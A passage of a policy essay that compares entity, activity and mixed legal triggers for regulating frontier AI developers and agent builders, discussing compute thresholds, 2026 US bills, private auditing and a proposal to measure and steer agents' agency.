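BIS's *Fintech regulation* (2021), by the economist Fernando Restoy, favours entity rules more strongly. It responds to banks that want technology companies to follow the same rules as they do when offering the same services ("same activity, same regulation"). Restoy sees little room to make those rules more alike without harming more important goals. He would instead add entity rules for large technology companies on competition and on keeping their services running, because the risks come from how their activities combine.

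Borio and colleagues would start with activity rules for these companies and add entity rules, since the failure of one company could interrupt many services at once. The company might have to move its financial work into a separate subsidiary so that financial rules don't apply to its search engine. A separate subsidiary could also help with a company like Google, where AI development is one business among many, but it would need to include all the relevant work. If the parent kept the data centres and ran agents for its own use, the rule would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

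Banking also shows that entity rules can fail, since the banks that sponsored conduits remained regulated throughout and risk built up anyway. Entity rules keep the supervisor in contact with the company, but the company can still exploit a badly written duty.

### Mixed triggers

A law can combine tests, and which companies it covers depends heavily on whether it joins them with "and" or "or". Suppose there are three companies and a law with two tests: training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and spending $1 billion a year on AI research.

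| Company | Largest training run | Yearly AI research spending | Both tests required | Either test enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist developer | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Efficient developer | 4 × 10^25 FLOP | $3 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Agent builder using rented models | None | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

Requiring a company to meet both tests protects smaller developers, but it exempts any company that stays below either limit. If meeting one test is enough, a company has to stay below both limits to avoid the rules. Neither version covers the agent builder, so lawmakers who want to include it need a third test based on what its agents do.

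An activity can also trigger duties that apply to the whole entity. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as a possible first step, that training one model above 10^26 FLOP could make a developer responsible for managing risk across the company. Regulators would then need the compute figure only to identify the company, and the duties would also cover its smaller models. Bommasani and colleagues likewise think compute works best as an easy first filter, if lawmakers use it at all. They want regulators to be able to change the threshold and to replace compute with another measure.

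The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress in 2026, combines an activity test with an entity test. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a frontier developer would need both to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and to have more than $50 million in revenue. Roll Call reports that further duties would start at $500 million. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate model development. A start-up with $30 million in revenue and a very large model could therefore lose its duties under California's SB 53 without gaining any federal ones.

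Under the draft, officials would still have to decide when a modified model counts as a different one, a problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped to avoid. Developers would have to publish a report for each new or substantially modified model, and the Commerce Department could write criteria for which modifications were substantial.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, appears closer to their proposal. One sponsor, Scott Franklin, says the bill ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its requirements would vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports.

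*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Because the definition includes systems, a company could be covered if it added excellent scaffolding to someone else's model. Open models that are only months behind would also be covered. But a company's status could change whenever a competitor released something better, and nobody could apply the test before the system existed. Regulators more often choose compute, revenue or spending because companies can predict whether they will meet those thresholds.

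### Who would check the developers?

Ball returned to entity regulation in a June 2026 essay, shortly before joining OpenAI. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarises his plan. Developers would publish safety frameworks under federal law, and private auditors would check whether the developers followed them. The government would certify the auditors without reviewing each model itself. The audits would cover how a developer controls the use of AI to build its next AI.

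Paul Roetzer, who runs SmarterX, an AI education company, asks who would do the auditing. By his generous estimate, the US has about 500 top AI researchers, and developers pay them far more than an auditor could. Some of the work, such as checking whether a company investigated a warning, needs other skills. But judging whether a new training method is safe probably needs people the developers also want to hire.

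Deciding what the auditors should look for may be even harder. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Ball observed that no specific law limited what developers could do with systems built by other AI systems. But he opposed setting standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. If he is right, regulators could use an entity trigger to identify the right companies years before anyone knows what to require of them beyond disclosure. Goemans and colleagues add that company-wide duties can turn into box-ticking, and that licences may protect established developers from new competitors.

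### Could the law measure agency directly?

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) proposes regulating how agent-like a system is. It separates agency from intelligence and divides agency into three parts: how rigidly a system holds its preferences, how far it works without human guidance, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles.

They would measure each part inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers would record these during tasks that call for more or less persistence, for example, and look for the direction in which the numbers change. To adjust the model's persistence, they would then apply

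new activations = old activations + α × v

where v is the direction associated with persistence and α sets how far to move along it. A second measuring tool would estimate the model's current level, and a controller would adjust α until the estimate reached a target between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers used a similar method to change a chatbot's internal picture of its user's age and education.

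A regulator could then set different limits for different work. It might require an agent controlling a power grid to have preferences that are easy to change, but let a research assistant work more independently. Boddy and Joseph also suggest compulsory tests before release, insurance premiums that rise with an agent's level of agency, and a maximum level of agency for all agents.

A trigger based on measured agency would be closer to the source of the risk than one based on training compute, and it could also identify a small but unusually independent model. But Boddy and Joseph give no experimental results for their proposal, and they say it needs testing across different agents and kinds of work.

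Scaffolding is a serious difficulty for this approach. Suppose a model scores low on persistence because it gives up after one failed attempt, but a simple program restarts it 500 times with notes on what went wrong. Together they form a very persistent agent, even though the model's score hasn't changed. A regulator would have to test the whole agent, including its tools. Anyone who downloaded the model could also remove the limit. For now, measured agency is more promising as one of the tests a covered developer must run than as the way to decide who is covered.

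### How do the approaches compare?

The table compares four designs by asking whether each would still apply after capability moved:

- The model rule uses a training-compute threshold, with no power to designate smaller models.
- The activity rule covers anyone whose agents can take listed actions, such as moving money or changing other people's computer systems, judged by their actual tools.
- The entity rule uses the $1 billion spending trigger with a common-control test, and covers everything the developer does with AI.
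- The mixed rule applies the activity and entity rules together and uses compute to choose models for closer testing.

The scores are judgements, and no study has measured them.

| Escape route | Model | Activity | Entity | Mixed | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer replaces training with longer reasoning or better algorithms | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong | The developer still spends heavily on research | High |
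| Product company adds tools and scaffolding | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | New tools change the agent's actions, not its training compute | Medium |
| Company runs many copies | Weak | Strong | Partial | Strong | The entity rule covers only copies that large developers run | Medium |
| Small company fine-tunes or distils a strong model | Weak | Partial | Weak | Partial | The activity rule starts only when its agents can take listed actions | Medium |
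| Developer keeps a model for internal use | Partial | Partial | Strong | Strong | The entity rule does not depend on release | High |
| Provider changes a product's stated purpose | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | The agent's actual tools stay the same | Medium |
| Several companies divide the development work | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong | Common-control tests miss independent partners | Medium |
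| Someone invents a new activity | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Only the entity rule can apply at once, and only to large developers | Medium |
| User runs a downloaded model privately | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Officials cannot see the activity, even if a rule forbids it | High |

Confidence is high where the result follows almost directly from the rule's wording. It is medium for most of the activity rule's strong scores, because they assume that a regulator can learn which tools an agent has. A strong score means only that the rule applies. OpenAI already had duties for its most capable public models when it saw warning signs in May 2026 and let the test continue.

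The model rule does worst here partly because the table leaves out the European Commission's power to designate smaller models. Compute also remains a useful measure before a model exists, when there are no actions to count.

The mixed rule scores best because it has the widest coverage, but wide coverage requires a large supervisory staff. Suppose the rule covers 12 large developers and 50,000 companies that run agents. A team of 36, the size of the AI Office's model-evaluation unit in August 2026, could assign three people to each developer. If the team supervised the other companies instead, each person would be responsible for almost 1,400 of them.

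An activity rule therefore needs a minimum scale at which it applies. For ordinary harms, the law could start with companies whose agents take many actions, much as the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Borio and colleagues similarly argue that financial activity rules meant to protect the whole system should be stricter for firms with a larger share of the activity. A few kinds of action are dangerous enough to need a rule at any scale, because one agent with access to a biological laboratory could do more harm than a million agents that book restaurants.

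Governments may have to regulate a different activity when people run models privately. An agent can help design a dangerous virus on a home computer, but its user still needs someone to make the DNA. Goemans and colleagues point to the American government's AI Action Plan, which calls for federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers with strong screening. A supplier that screens every order can refuse a dangerous one without knowing whether AI helped design it.
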